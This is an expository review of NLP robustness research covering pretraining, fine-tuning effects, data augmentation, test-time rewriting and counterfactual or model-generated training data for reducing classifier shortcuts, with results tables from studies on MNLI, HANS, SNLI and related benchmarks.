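If pretrained models are robust because they learn more from a few examples, then models that need fewer examples might be more robust in general. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested this on 14 datasets for natural language inference, sentiment analysis and question answering. They call a model more sample-efficient if it needs fewer training examples to reach a given in-distribution score. The table shows whether three ways of increasing sample efficiency also raised average effective robustness:

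| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT models | No | Yes | No |
| RoBERTa pretrained on more text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning with a prompt | With little data | With little data | Not tested |

Prompts stopped helping at about 1,000 training examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. Zero-shot use didn't improve on prompt-based fine-tuning, although zero-shot models had looked more robust in Awadalla and colleagues' question-answering study.

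Results on some datasets also differed from the average. Larger models trained on SST-2 had lower effective robustness on IMDb, because increasing model size didn't help with the much longer reviews. Pretraining on more text didn't raise average robustness in question answering, but it helped on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Learning quickly from training examples is therefore not enough for robustness if those examples lack what the new text requires.

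### How fine-tuning can erase robustness

A pretrained model may lose useful knowledge during fine-tuning. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama et al. (2021) gave RoBERTa Large inference questions as sentences with a missing word, such as "yes" or "no", so that it could answer without training on the task. It scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. After fine-tuning on 512 MNLI examples per label, its score rose to 84.3% on MNLI but fell to 54.8% on HANS.

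A random sample of that size would contain only about three of the 727 strict counterexamples, so training did little to discourage the shortcut. Utama and colleagues then penalized moving the weights far from their pretrained values. This brought the HANS score back up to 60.2% and lowered the MNLI score only to 82.7%.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that damage can occur even when every training label is right, so conflicting evidence isn't the only cause. In a two-layer network, the first layer turns the input into features, and the second, called the head, turns the features into an answer. Fine-tuning changes features only in directions that the training data cover, but the head applies to every direction.

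Suppose a model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has found the ideal feature weights, b₁ = b₂ = 1, while the head v starts at 0. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. Training only the head gives v = 1, which makes the model correct for every input, including those where x₂ is not 0.

Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together and stops when v·b₁ = 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model fits the training data perfectly, but b₂ is still 1, so for an input of (0, 1) it predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

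Across ten image datasets, fine-tuning the whole model averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% out-of-distribution, while training only the head averaged 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything did better than either, because the head needed to change less during fine-tuning and the features stayed closer to their pretrained values. Fine-tuning could still be better when the shift was small or the pretrained features were poor.

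Fine-tuning doesn't always make language models less robust either. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning with prompting, using the same number of examples and the same models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters. It found that fine-tuned models can generalise well to new domains, so some of the apparent advantage of prompting may come from comparing prompted models with smaller fine-tuned ones. Prompted models can also depend on the examples they are given. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) tested its model on HANS and found that it did best when the examples in the prompt had the same grammatical structure as the test item, though larger size and more pretraining seemed to reduce this dependence.

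## How much does augmenting labelled text add to a pretrained model?

Pretraining can fill gaps in a task's training data. General-purpose augmentation is meant to fill the same gaps by rewording, corrupting or translating existing examples. Unlike counterexamples, the new examples are not designed to correct a known bias.

Text is harder to alter safely than images. Feng, Gangal and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP* that vision researchers routinely crop photographs, flip them or shift their colours, but it is less obvious which changes to a sentence leave its label correct. Altered copies must also differ enough from the originals to teach the model something, but not so much that they no longer represent the task. EDA's random word edits, which lowered several scores on BOSS, often seem to change the text too much.

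### Corrupting and rebuilding sentences

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, use a pretrained model to keep the altered sentences natural. Their method has four steps:

1. Pick a share of the words in a training example at random. Hide 80% of them, replace 10% with random words and leave 10% as they are.
2. Have a masked language model, which has learned to fill in hidden words, rebuild the sentence by sampling a word for each picked position.
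3. Keep the original label, or let a classifier trained on the original data label the new sentence.
4. Repeat this several times per example (five in the experiments), then train the final model on the original and rebuilt sentences together.

Changing "the zip broke after two days" to "the strap broke after three days" leaves it a complaint, but changing "the zip never broke" to "the zip soon broke" means it needs a new label. A classifier can supply that label if it is accurate enough. In tests on reviews of baby clothes, labels from a weak classifier made results worse, while an accurate classifier worked best when it gave probabilities instead of a single label.

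Ng and colleagues trained models on one domain at a time and tested them on the others. These are some of the average out-of-distribution accuracies:

| Model | Test data | No augmentation | EDA | Back-translation | SSMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Amazon, ten product categories | 66.3 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| ConvNet | Amazon, ten product categories | 67.6 | 66.0 | 68.1 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa Base | MNLI | 80.6 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
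| RoBERTa Base | ANLI | 43.8 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |

Ng and colleagues summarise their results as gains of 0.8 points on Amazon reviews and 1.8 on MNLI. The Amazon gain comes only from LSTMs and ConvNets that started with random word vectors, so it isn't evidence about pretrained classifiers. It also doesn't separate the effect of augmentation from that of pretraining, because a pretrained RoBERTa reconstructed the sentences used for augmentation and may have passed on some information from its pretraining.

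The MNLI gain is more relevant here because the classifier was pretrained. Its in-distribution accuracy also rose, from 84.3% to 85.7%, so the robustness gap shrank only from 3.7 points to 3.3. Most of the benefit was a general improvement in accuracy. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models, SSMBA raised in-distribution accuracy by 6 points but left out-of-distribution accuracy unchanged.

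### Augmentation for question answering

Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, had worked for question answering before BERT. *QANet* (2018) used it to paraphrase training text for a network without large-scale pretraining. In *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering* (2019), Longpre, Lu and colleagues hoped it would also help a pretrained model generalise to new domains.

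The researchers translated questions and passages into German and back to paraphrase them. They then searched each new passage for the original answer string or, failing that, for words with similar spelling. They dropped questions whose answers they couldn't find. They trained XLNet Large on six datasets, with different amounts of paraphrased text, and tested it on six others.

The larger pretrained model averaged 68.1 F1 on the six new datasets without paraphrases. The twelve reported augmented versions, the best from a wider search, scored between 65.6 and 67.5. All twelve are compared with a single baseline run, so a lucky run could account for some of the difference, but there is no sign of a benefit. Choosing the hardest examples to paraphrase didn't help either. The smaller BERT Base did gain slightly.

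Training on segments without answers was simpler than paraphrasing and worked better. Long passages have to be cut into segments, and developers usually discard those without an answer during training, even though the model will receive such segments in use. Keeping them, and allowing the model to output no answer, raised XLNet Base's out-of-distribution score from 59.6 to 61.2. These segments added a situation missing from the training data, whereas the paraphrases mostly repeated situations it already covered.

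SSMBA did worse than back-translation on this task. In *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021) used it to augment SQuAD and fine-tuned BERT Base on the result. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 81.3% to 78.2% on SQuAD, from 60.7% to 56.6% on Amazon reviews, and from 45.3% to 40.0% on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. Replacing one name in a passage can make its question unanswerable, while removing a few words from a film review usually leaves its sentiment unchanged. However, Lee and colleagues used a single corruption rate of 25%, whereas Ng and colleagues had tuned the rate for each dataset, so a lower rate might have reduced accuracy less.

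Their own method keeps the words unchanged and multiplies their vectors by random noise. A small network learns how much noise to apply to each word without making the correct answer unlikely. The method raised BERT's scores by about 0.6 to 2.2 points on the five out-of-distribution sets. T5-small gained 2.2 points on BioASQ but less than half a point on Wikipedia and Amazon, and its score on Reddit fell.

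Labelled data from other sources helped far more than augmentation. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, fine-tuned BERT on questions people typed into Google and tested it on six other datasets. Adding five more question-answering datasets to the training data raised the average score from 32.9% to 42.7%. Adding an EDA-edited copy of every question instead lowered it to 32.4%.

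### Has pretraining already supplied the variety?

Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) propose in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* that pretraining and generic augmentation help in the same way, by exposing a model to unusual words and sentence structures. On this view, a model already trained on billions of words gains little from a few thousand paraphrases.

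The main evidence comes from classifiers trained on only 500 examples. Augmentation raised average accuracy by 3.8 points for LSTMs and 1.13 for BERT, and lowered it by 0.14 for RoBERTa, which had much more pretraining than BERT. The LSTM figure comes from the paper that introduced EDA, a word-editing method, and covers only that method on a slightly different set of tasks. The BERT and RoBERTa figures use the better result from EDA and back-translation, which should have favoured augmentation.

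These scores are all in-distribution. They show that augmentation became less useful for learning the familiar task, but a method that doesn't change them could still help on out-of-distribution text.

Evidence from film reviews supports the explanation. Longpre, Wang and DuBois collected reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but an LSTM classified correctly only with it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words found nowhere else in the data, while a hundred random reviews contained 116 on average. Augmentation and pretraining therefore seem to have helped with the same unusual texts.

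SSMBA's result on MNLI is harder to explain this way. RoBERTa Base both rebuilt the sentences and was fine-tuned on them, so the new wording should have been familiar to it, but it still gained 1.8 points. A model that learned in pretraining that two wordings are both plausible may still treat them differently after fine-tuning. Reassigned labels could also have contributed to the gain.

If the redundancy hypothesis is right, augmentation should help a pretrained model only when it adds patterns that matter for the task and were absent from pretraining. Specialised text is a natural place to look for such patterns. *Data Augmentation for Biomedical Factoid Question Answering* (2022) tested back-translation on a small set of BioASQ training questions and passages. ALBERT's score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 89.6 to 91.4 with French as the intermediate language and to 92.7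 with French, Spanish and German.

By contrast, back-translating general text lowered XLNet's BioASQ score in all twelve 2019 settings. The comparison fits the prediction, but the biomedical test was in-distribution. The training set also had fewer than 3,000 examples, so any extra biomedical training text might have helped, whether or not its patterns were new to the model.

Later work on small classifiers found similar results. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, found that paraphrases from large language models were worth their cost only when developers started with very few examples. Older methods often did as well or better.

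Repeating examples can also produce much of the apparent benefit of new wording. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, augmented the five rarest emotions in a set of Reddit comments. Using three copies of each rare example raised one pretrained model's F1 on those emotions from 0.21 to 0.33. These scores are in-distribution too, but they show why an augmentation study needs duplicated examples as a control.

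The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that simple edits such as EDA often lower large language models' performance on most tasks. Yet these models are still sensitive to wording after pretraining. *RoParQ* (2025) tested them on paraphrases of standard exam questions and found that larger models were generally more consistent, but that gaps remained. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question raised its consistency score from 2.19 to 2.63, which is comparable to much larger models. Augmentation may therefore still be useful when it trains for consistency directly.

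### New domains and adversarial edits

Gokhale and colleagues also tested whether changes to the training data that help with new domains protect a model against deliberate edits. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for natural language inference and BERT for question answering, then tested each on datasets from other sources and on automatically edited versions of familiar test items. The edits included swapped letters and substituted words. Besides adding data, they tried filtering, which keeps only the 10% of training examples that simple models find hardest. These are the average scores:

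| Task | Training data | Original items | New datasets | Edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Unchanged | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 |
| | With another dataset | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 |
| | With EDA copies | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 |
| | Filtered | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Question answering | Unchanged | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
| | With other datasets | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| | With EDA copies | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
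| | Filtered | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

In question answering, EDA helped slightly on edited items and hurt slightly on new datasets. The gain was largest on items edited with EDA itself, the kind of edits the model had trained on. The benefit didn't always extend to other edits. In the inference task, training on EDA copies lowered accuracy on items with swapped letters from 81.3% to 77.7%.

Filtering did the opposite in the inference task, raising the average on new datasets by 4 points and lowering accuracy on edited items by 15. The table suggests that filtering mainly damaged ordinary accuracy, although Gokhale and colleagues conclude that it harms adversarial robustness. The filtered model scored only 62.6% on the original items and no lower on the edited ones, while the unfiltered model scored 10 points lower on the edited items. However, an attack that searched for each model's weaknesses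 needed slightly fewer attempts to fool the filtered model, 51 instead of 54.

### Rewording the input at test time

A developer who can't retrain a model can reword its inputs instead. The model answers several versions of the same input, and the developer gets the final answer by taking a vote or averaging the model's probabilities.

O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, tried this on the sentiment and toxicity tests from BOSS and on news articles rewritten as social media posts. A language model with 7 billion parameters produced four versions of each input, imitating examples from the classifier's training data. The last column gives the rewriting model's own accuracy when the researchers asked it to do the task directly:

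| Out-of-distribution test | BERT | BERT with rewriting | T5-large | T5-large with rewriting | Rewriting model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 52.1 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 59.8 | 50.6 |
| Toxicity | 53.9 | 61.1 | 58.8 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| News topics | 88.6 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 80.5 |

Rewriting added 4.5 points on average for BERT and 2.7 for T5-large. Inserting or substituting individual words at test time slightly lowered BERT's average. On toxicity, plain paraphrases worked better than imitation, but asking the rewriting model directly for the label worked better than either. BERT's gains on toxicity came only from harmless comments. A rewrite may soften a toxic comment, which would be a serious drawback in content moderation.

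Falcon-7B, a larger model prompted with examples, lost 0.7 points on average. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models benefit less. Falcon is a poor test of this, since it scored 26% on the four-way news task, about the same as guessing, and 17% on the in-distribution toxicity test.

Experiments on newer models give better evidence. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) tested paraphrasing on the Claude 4.5 family with 400 questions from each of six general benchmarks, none designed to measure distribution shift. For Haiku, the smallest model, voting over answers to paraphrased questions raised average accuracy by 1.8 points. Voting over repeated answers to the original wording raised it by 0.9 points, so about half of the gain came from asking more than once.

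Typing errors made Haiku's answers disagree on 38% of questions, compared with 27% for paraphrases, but raised accuracy less. Voting works when different versions of a question lead to different mistakes, but a garbled question can just produce more mistakes.

On exam questions in 14 languages, the gain from paraphrasing shrank as the models got stronger:

| Model | One answer | Vote over paraphrases |
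|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 79.75 | 82.50 |
| Sonnet | 85.50 | 87.50 |
| Opus | 88.25 | 88.50 |

Opus gained only one correct answer on the 400 questions, while Haiku gained 11. Even with several calls per question, Haiku remained less accurate than Sonnet with one call.

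## Can language models write training data that removes a classifier's biases?

Counterfactual augmentation deliberately changes a text's label, whereas general-purpose augmentation usually tries to keep it. An editor alters a training text just enough to make a different label correct, and the classifier trains on both versions. Any word the editor leaves unchanged then appears with both labels, so it no longer predicts either.

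For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 IMDb film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Linear classifiers trained only on the original reviews associated "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. Editors rarely changed such words, so the words stopped predicting sentiment once the edited reviews were added to the training set.

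The table compares 3,400 original reviews with an equal number made up of originals and their edited versions. The SVM is a linear classifier that ignores word order:

| Test data | SVM, originals | SVM, with edits | BERT, originals | BERT, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IMDb | 85.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited IMDb | 54.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
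| Twitter | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

BERT scored 86.1% on edited reviews without having trained on any, while the SVM did little better than guessing. Pretraining had apparently removed much of BERT's dependence on irrelevant words. Training on edited reviews still raised BERT's accuracy by 4 to 5 points on text from other sources, and lowered it by less than 2 points on ordinary IMDb reviews.

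### Why human edits helped less with inference

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for SNLI, a natural language inference dataset whose first sentences describe everyday scenes. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, fine-tuned RoBERTa Base on 8,300 of these original and edited pairs, and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The model trained on the edited set was no more accurate on MNLI. It was more accurate than a model trained on only the 1,700 original pairs, so the edits helped, but no more than the same number of new examples would have. Crowdworkers seem to take about as long to edit an example as to write one.

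The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. RoBERTa handled negation worse after training on the edits than after training on the 1,700 originals alone, in a test that added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why a correct edit can harm the model trained on it. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza. An editor changes "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking", which turns an entailment into a contradiction. The model learns that the verb matters. But "two" now appears with both labels, so the model also learns to ignore the number, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction.

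Their linear model makes this precise. Let the label y be +1 or −1. Each example has two genuine cues, x₁ and x₂, and a spurious one, x₃, whose average values are yμ₁, yμ₂ and yμ₃. An ideal editor who changes only x₁ produces a copy with label −y, in which x₁ averages −yμ₁ and the other cues keep their old values. Over the originals and copies together,

average of y·x₁ = μ₁

average of y·x₂ = ½(μ₂ − μ₂) = 0

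average of y·x₃ = ½(μ₃ − μ₃) = 0.

Least-squares regression therefore gives both x₂ and x₃ a weight of zero, which removes the spurious cue, as intended, but also a genuine one. If the edited cues carry too little of the total signal, the model performs worse than it would have without augmentation.

Joshi and He found the same effect in real data. They sorted the SNLI edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, or on 1,400 ordinary examples. These are some of the accuracies on test examples of each type:

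| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Edits that insert words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Including more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI even when the total number of examples stayed at 1,400. But variety grew too slowly as more human edits were collected, so these edits beat ordinary examples only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples.

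The benefit also depended on pretraining. Human edits changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa had probably learned more of the genuine cues from ordinary examples, so edits that covered only a few of those cues could reduce its accuracy more.

The edits also strengthened a familiar bias. Negation words predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited set than in the originals. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

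### Measuring a bias and filtering it out

A language model can write far more examples than a team of editors, and more varied ones. Methods that use one to reduce bias generally involve these steps, though the order of filtering and labelling varies:

1. Find a pattern that predicts the label but shouldn't, or examples the current classifier finds difficult.
2. Prompt a language model, or fine-tune one, to write new examples.
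3. Filter out examples that are garbled, copied or biased.
4. Label the rest, by trusting the label the generator aimed for, asking another classifier, or paying people.
5. Retrain the classifier on the new examples, with or without the old ones.

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, measure bias with a z-statistic. For a feature, such as a word, that occurs in n examples, let p be the share of those examples with a given label and p₀ the share expected if the feature had no relation to the label. Then

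z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

With three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3. Suppose "outdoors" occurs in 200 examples and 60% of them are entailments. Then

z = (0.600 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 200) = 0.267 / 0.0333 = 8.

Chance would very rarely produce a z above 3, so a correlation with a z this high is almost certainly real. But z measures how confident we can be that a correlation exists, not how strong it is. The same 60% share in only 20 examples gives z = 2.5, while a 36% share in 20,000 examples also gives z = 8.

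Wu and colleagues applied it to single words, pairs of words, sentence length and the overlap between the two sentences. They also included the predictions of a BERT model given only the second sentence, which can pick up biases nobody has named. Their filter builds a dataset in batches. After each batch, it finds the features most strongly associated with each label and rejects new examples that would strengthen those associations. If "outdoors" is associated with entailment, for example, the filter would reject a new entailment containing the word but could keep a contradiction containing it.

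The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older text generator, on SNLI. A RoBERTa classifier removed generated examples whose labels looked wrong, and the bias filter then rejected about 85% of the rest because GPT-2 had learned the dataset's biases along with the task. Adding its unfiltered output to the training data would have strengthened those biases. They then trained GPT-2 further to avoid biased features and filtered its new output.

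With both MNLI and the generated examples filtered, BERT Base's accuracy on HANS, the test of shortcuts based on shared words, rose from 54.4% to 67.7%. Its MNLI accuracy fell by about one point. Keeping all of MNLI and adding only filtered examples avoided that loss but helped less on HANS, and stronger models gained less than BERT did:

| Model | HANS, trained on MNLI | HANS, with filtered examples added |
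|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 54.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa Base | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa Large | 75.7 | 78.7 |
| ALBERT XXLarge | 76.3 | 79.1 |

HANS scores varied by several points between runs, so the last two gains are uncertain. Targeting a bias seemed to work better than general rewording. On seven adversarial tests, BERT Base averaged 71.2% after training on MNLI and 75.4% after training on the fully filtered data. An earlier study that used back-translation reached 73.3%.

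### New examples and machine edits

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built the dataset *WANLI* by generating new examples, whereas filtering only removes existing ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa Large on MNLI and picked out the quarter of the training examples on which its confidence in the right answer fluctuated most, because more examples like these would be useful. For each one, they found four others that had the same label and that the model represented similarly, which often meant that they required similar reasoning. They gave all five to a version of GPT-3 and asked for another of the same kind.

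One group of examples involved complementary percentages, such as a 5% chance of no defect and a 95% chance of a defect. GPT-3 responded with a theatre-style case in which 1% of the seats are vacant and 99% are occupied. The researchers kept the half of the output on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most during training. Crowdworkers then labelled the examples and could revise or discard them. They revised only 3.5% of the 107,885 examples in the final dataset. These are some of RoBERTa Large's scores after training on different data:

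| Training data | Examples | HANS | ANLI | Fact checking (FEVER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 32.4 | 68.3 |
| MNLI and Wu and colleagues' examples | 754,000 | 80.5 | 33.4 | 68.7 |
| MNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0 | 36.8 | 70.8 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 41.1 | 70.1 |

On HANS and ANLI, models trained on WANLI alone did much better than models trained on WANLI and MNLI together. In the combined data, MNLI examples outnumber WANLI examples by almost four to one, and the old shortcuts still work on them.

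WANLI also has biases. A simple classifier given only the second sentence of each pair predicted 41.6% of the labels correctly, compared with about 33% by chance. The figure for MNLI was higher, at 49.6%, but WANLI has new correlations between its labels and words such as "second" and "was". GPT-3 was also poor at writing contradictions, which make up only 15% of the dataset.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, used GPT-3 to make the kind of edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected from people. They split the first sentence of an SNLI pair into phrases, blanked out one phrase at a time, and asked GPT-3 to fill the gap so that a chosen new label l′ would be correct. Simple rules removed copied text and edits that depended on negation words or shared words. A DeBERTa classifier then scored each remaining edit by

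Δ = p(l′ | edited pair) − p(l′ | original pair),

and the researchers kept edits that made the new label much more likely.

People who checked a sample agreed with the intended label for 83.1% of the machine edits and 82.6% of the human edits. Humans were better at turning entailments into contradictions (86.4% against 78.5%), perhaps because they used negation more often. The machine edits were much more varied, with a self-BLEU (a measure of how much examples repeat one another's wording) of 0.23, against 0.79 for the human edits.

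Chen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa Large on each kind of data. These are plain averages of the published scores on seven robustness tests and on three datasets from other sources:

| Training data | Examples | Robustness tests | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| With human edits | 108,330 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| With DISCO edits | 165,418 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
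| DISCO data only | 75,000 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| WANLI only | 102,885 | 72.4 | 77.8 |

DISCO's gain on the robustness tests is 6.5 points in the published summary but 5.1 points in the table. The comparison with human edits is unequal because DISCO added almost eight times as many examples. Human edits produced more than half of DISCO's gain on the robustness tests but none of its gain on other datasets. This fits Joshi and He's explanation, since other datasets require cues that a few thousand minimal edits may not cover.

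Despite its low average, WANLI gave 89.4% on HANS, compared with 65.8% for the SNLI sample. On a test with distracting or misspelled text, it gave only 56.5%, compared with 69.5% for the SNLI sample, so a dataset that corrects one weakness can leave or create another.

Edits may not need to be minimal. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model rewrite more of each film review while steering the text towards the opposite sentiment. In some settings, training on these looser rewrites worked better than training on human edits.

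### Variety, inherited bias and wrong labels

Newer generators write more fluently, but recent studies still find problems with variety. The 2026 paper *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* lists amplified biases among the known risks, along with a gradual loss of low-probability events when models train on generated text. That loss is especially concerning here because the examples that break a shortcut are rare by definition.

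Using several generators seems to help. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), which included models as large as Llama 3.1 70B, found that drawing generated data from more diverse sources reduced this narrowing of a model's output. Fine-tuning on generated data still lowered adversarial robustness but preserved output quality, while human data tended to lower both. Detailed prompts can also increase variety, but *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) warns that too many constraints can make it harder for the generator to reflect real patterns. Its method recombines attributes of existing texts, as a genetic algorithm recombines genes.

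Generated data can also carry the generator's social biases into the classifier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, call this "bias inheritance". They varied the share of generated data across ten tasks and six types of bias, and traced the inheritance to mismatches in values, in data about social groups and in the overall data distribution. A filter that checks only for word overlap or negation would miss these biases.

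Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether training a model on text from a copy of itself makes it rely more on its existing shortcuts. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to classify MNLI pairs and another to write them. They then trained the classifier further on the generated pairs, without filtering out biased or mislabeled ones, and tested it on HANS.

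The generator exaggerated the pattern behind the shortcut. In 3.9% of generated entailments, every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, compared with 1.6% of the original entailments. But complete overlap also became more common under the other labels, so the share of such pairs that were entailments rose only from 90% to 92%, making the shortcut hardly more reliable.

This may explain why the damage was limited. Zhang and Pavlick expected accuracy to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS, but this pattern was clear only when the classifier had started with 20,000 MNLI examples. In most settings, though, further training on original MNLI data raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than training on generated data. When they selected generated pairs so that overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on the counterexamples fell towards zero.

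Wrong labels can do more harm than biased text. In *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, Stacey and Rei (2023) wanted a small model trained on SNLI to work on the genres in MNLI. They described four genres, such as popular magazine articles, to GPT-3 without giving it examples. GPT-3 wrote first sentences, then a second sentence for each label to go with each one, producing about 48,000 pairs.

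They used these pairs to train TinyBERT, a model with 4.4 million parameters. In one version, TinyBERT learned the labels GPT-3 had aimed for. In the other, it learned to match the probabilities that a BERT "teacher" gave to each label, by minimising

Σ (p − q)²,

where p is TinyBERT's probability, q is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all examples and labels. The teacher had trained only on SNLI.

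| Training | SNLI | Genres GPT-3 imitated and one other | Five further genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 78.3 | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| With GPT-3's labels | 78.2 | 45.6 | 46.5 |
| Teacher, SNLI only | 80.3 | 55.8 | 57.7 |
| Teacher, with GPT-3's text | 80.5 | 57.2 | 59.9 |

Training on GPT-3's own labels lowered accuracy on new genres by almost 9 points but hardly changed accuracy on SNLI, so an in-distribution test would not have revealed the damage. Training on the same text with the teacher's labels helped, even on genres GPT-3 hadn't imitated.

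Label quality also depends on the task. *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024), a survey, reports that generated counterfactuals can reduce spurious correlations in sentiment analysis and natural language inference, but may be of low quality in relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things in a text are related. *SALAD* (2025), which generates counterfactuals with simple prompts, switches labels only between entailment and contradiction. This avoids the neutral label, which is often hard to distinguish from contradiction.

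### Predictable text and forgetting

Generated text could also help for a reason unrelated to bias. It tends to be predictable (low perplexity), so fine-tuning on it may change the model less and preserve more of what it learned in pretraining.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on generated answers lost less ability on other tasks than models fine-tuned on the original reference answers. The researchers linked this to the generated answers having fewer hard-to-predict words. Fine-tuning on the reference answers with such words excluded from training gave a similar benefit. Studies that compare generated with human-written data should therefore include this control, because a benefit that appears to come from new content may come from more predictable wording.

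The result concerns instruction-following models, and it doesn't show that training on predictable text corrects a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. WANLI's method selected examples for which the classifier's predictions were uncertain. The two approaches can be compatible, since a pair of sentences can have predictable wording and still be hard to classify.

### Augmentation, or the generator's pretraining?

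In most of these experiments, a larger or better-trained model helped make the data. GPT-3 wrote the DISCO edits and a DeBERTa classifier chose among them, so the augmentation could have passed on to RoBERTa what those models had learned in pretraining.

Stacey and Rei's results suggest that this accounts for part of the gain. GPT-3's text added 1.4 to 1.8 points on the MNLI genres when the teacher was stronger than the student, but only about 0.4 points when the two had the same architecture, whether BERT or DeBERTa. The student's own strength can't explain the difference, because the same BERT student gained about 0.4 points with a BERT teacher and 1.8 with a DeBERTa teacher. Zhang and Pavlick used copies of the same model as generator and classifier, and their generated data had no general advantage over the original data.

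Some of the benefit on HANS doesn't require a generator. In another of Stacey and Rei's experiments, a small RoBERTa model scored 61.8% with ordinary teaching and 65.1% when they added 4,695 generated pairs with high word overlap. Repeating the existing MNLI examples that small models got wrong raised the score to 65.9%. As in the earlier experiments on rare counterexamples, the training data already contained much of what the model needed. The result was reversed for new genres, where repeating difficult SNLI examples lowered TinyBERT's accuracy.

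If the gain comes from the large model, a developer might do better to use that model for the task directly. Stacey and Rei decided against this in 2023 because generative models still did worse than fine-tuned classifiers at natural language inference. That reason has weakened as prompted models have improved, especially on unfamiliar text. A developer can test which works better by labelling a few hundred target texts by hand and using them to compare the prompted generator with the classifier trained on its output.

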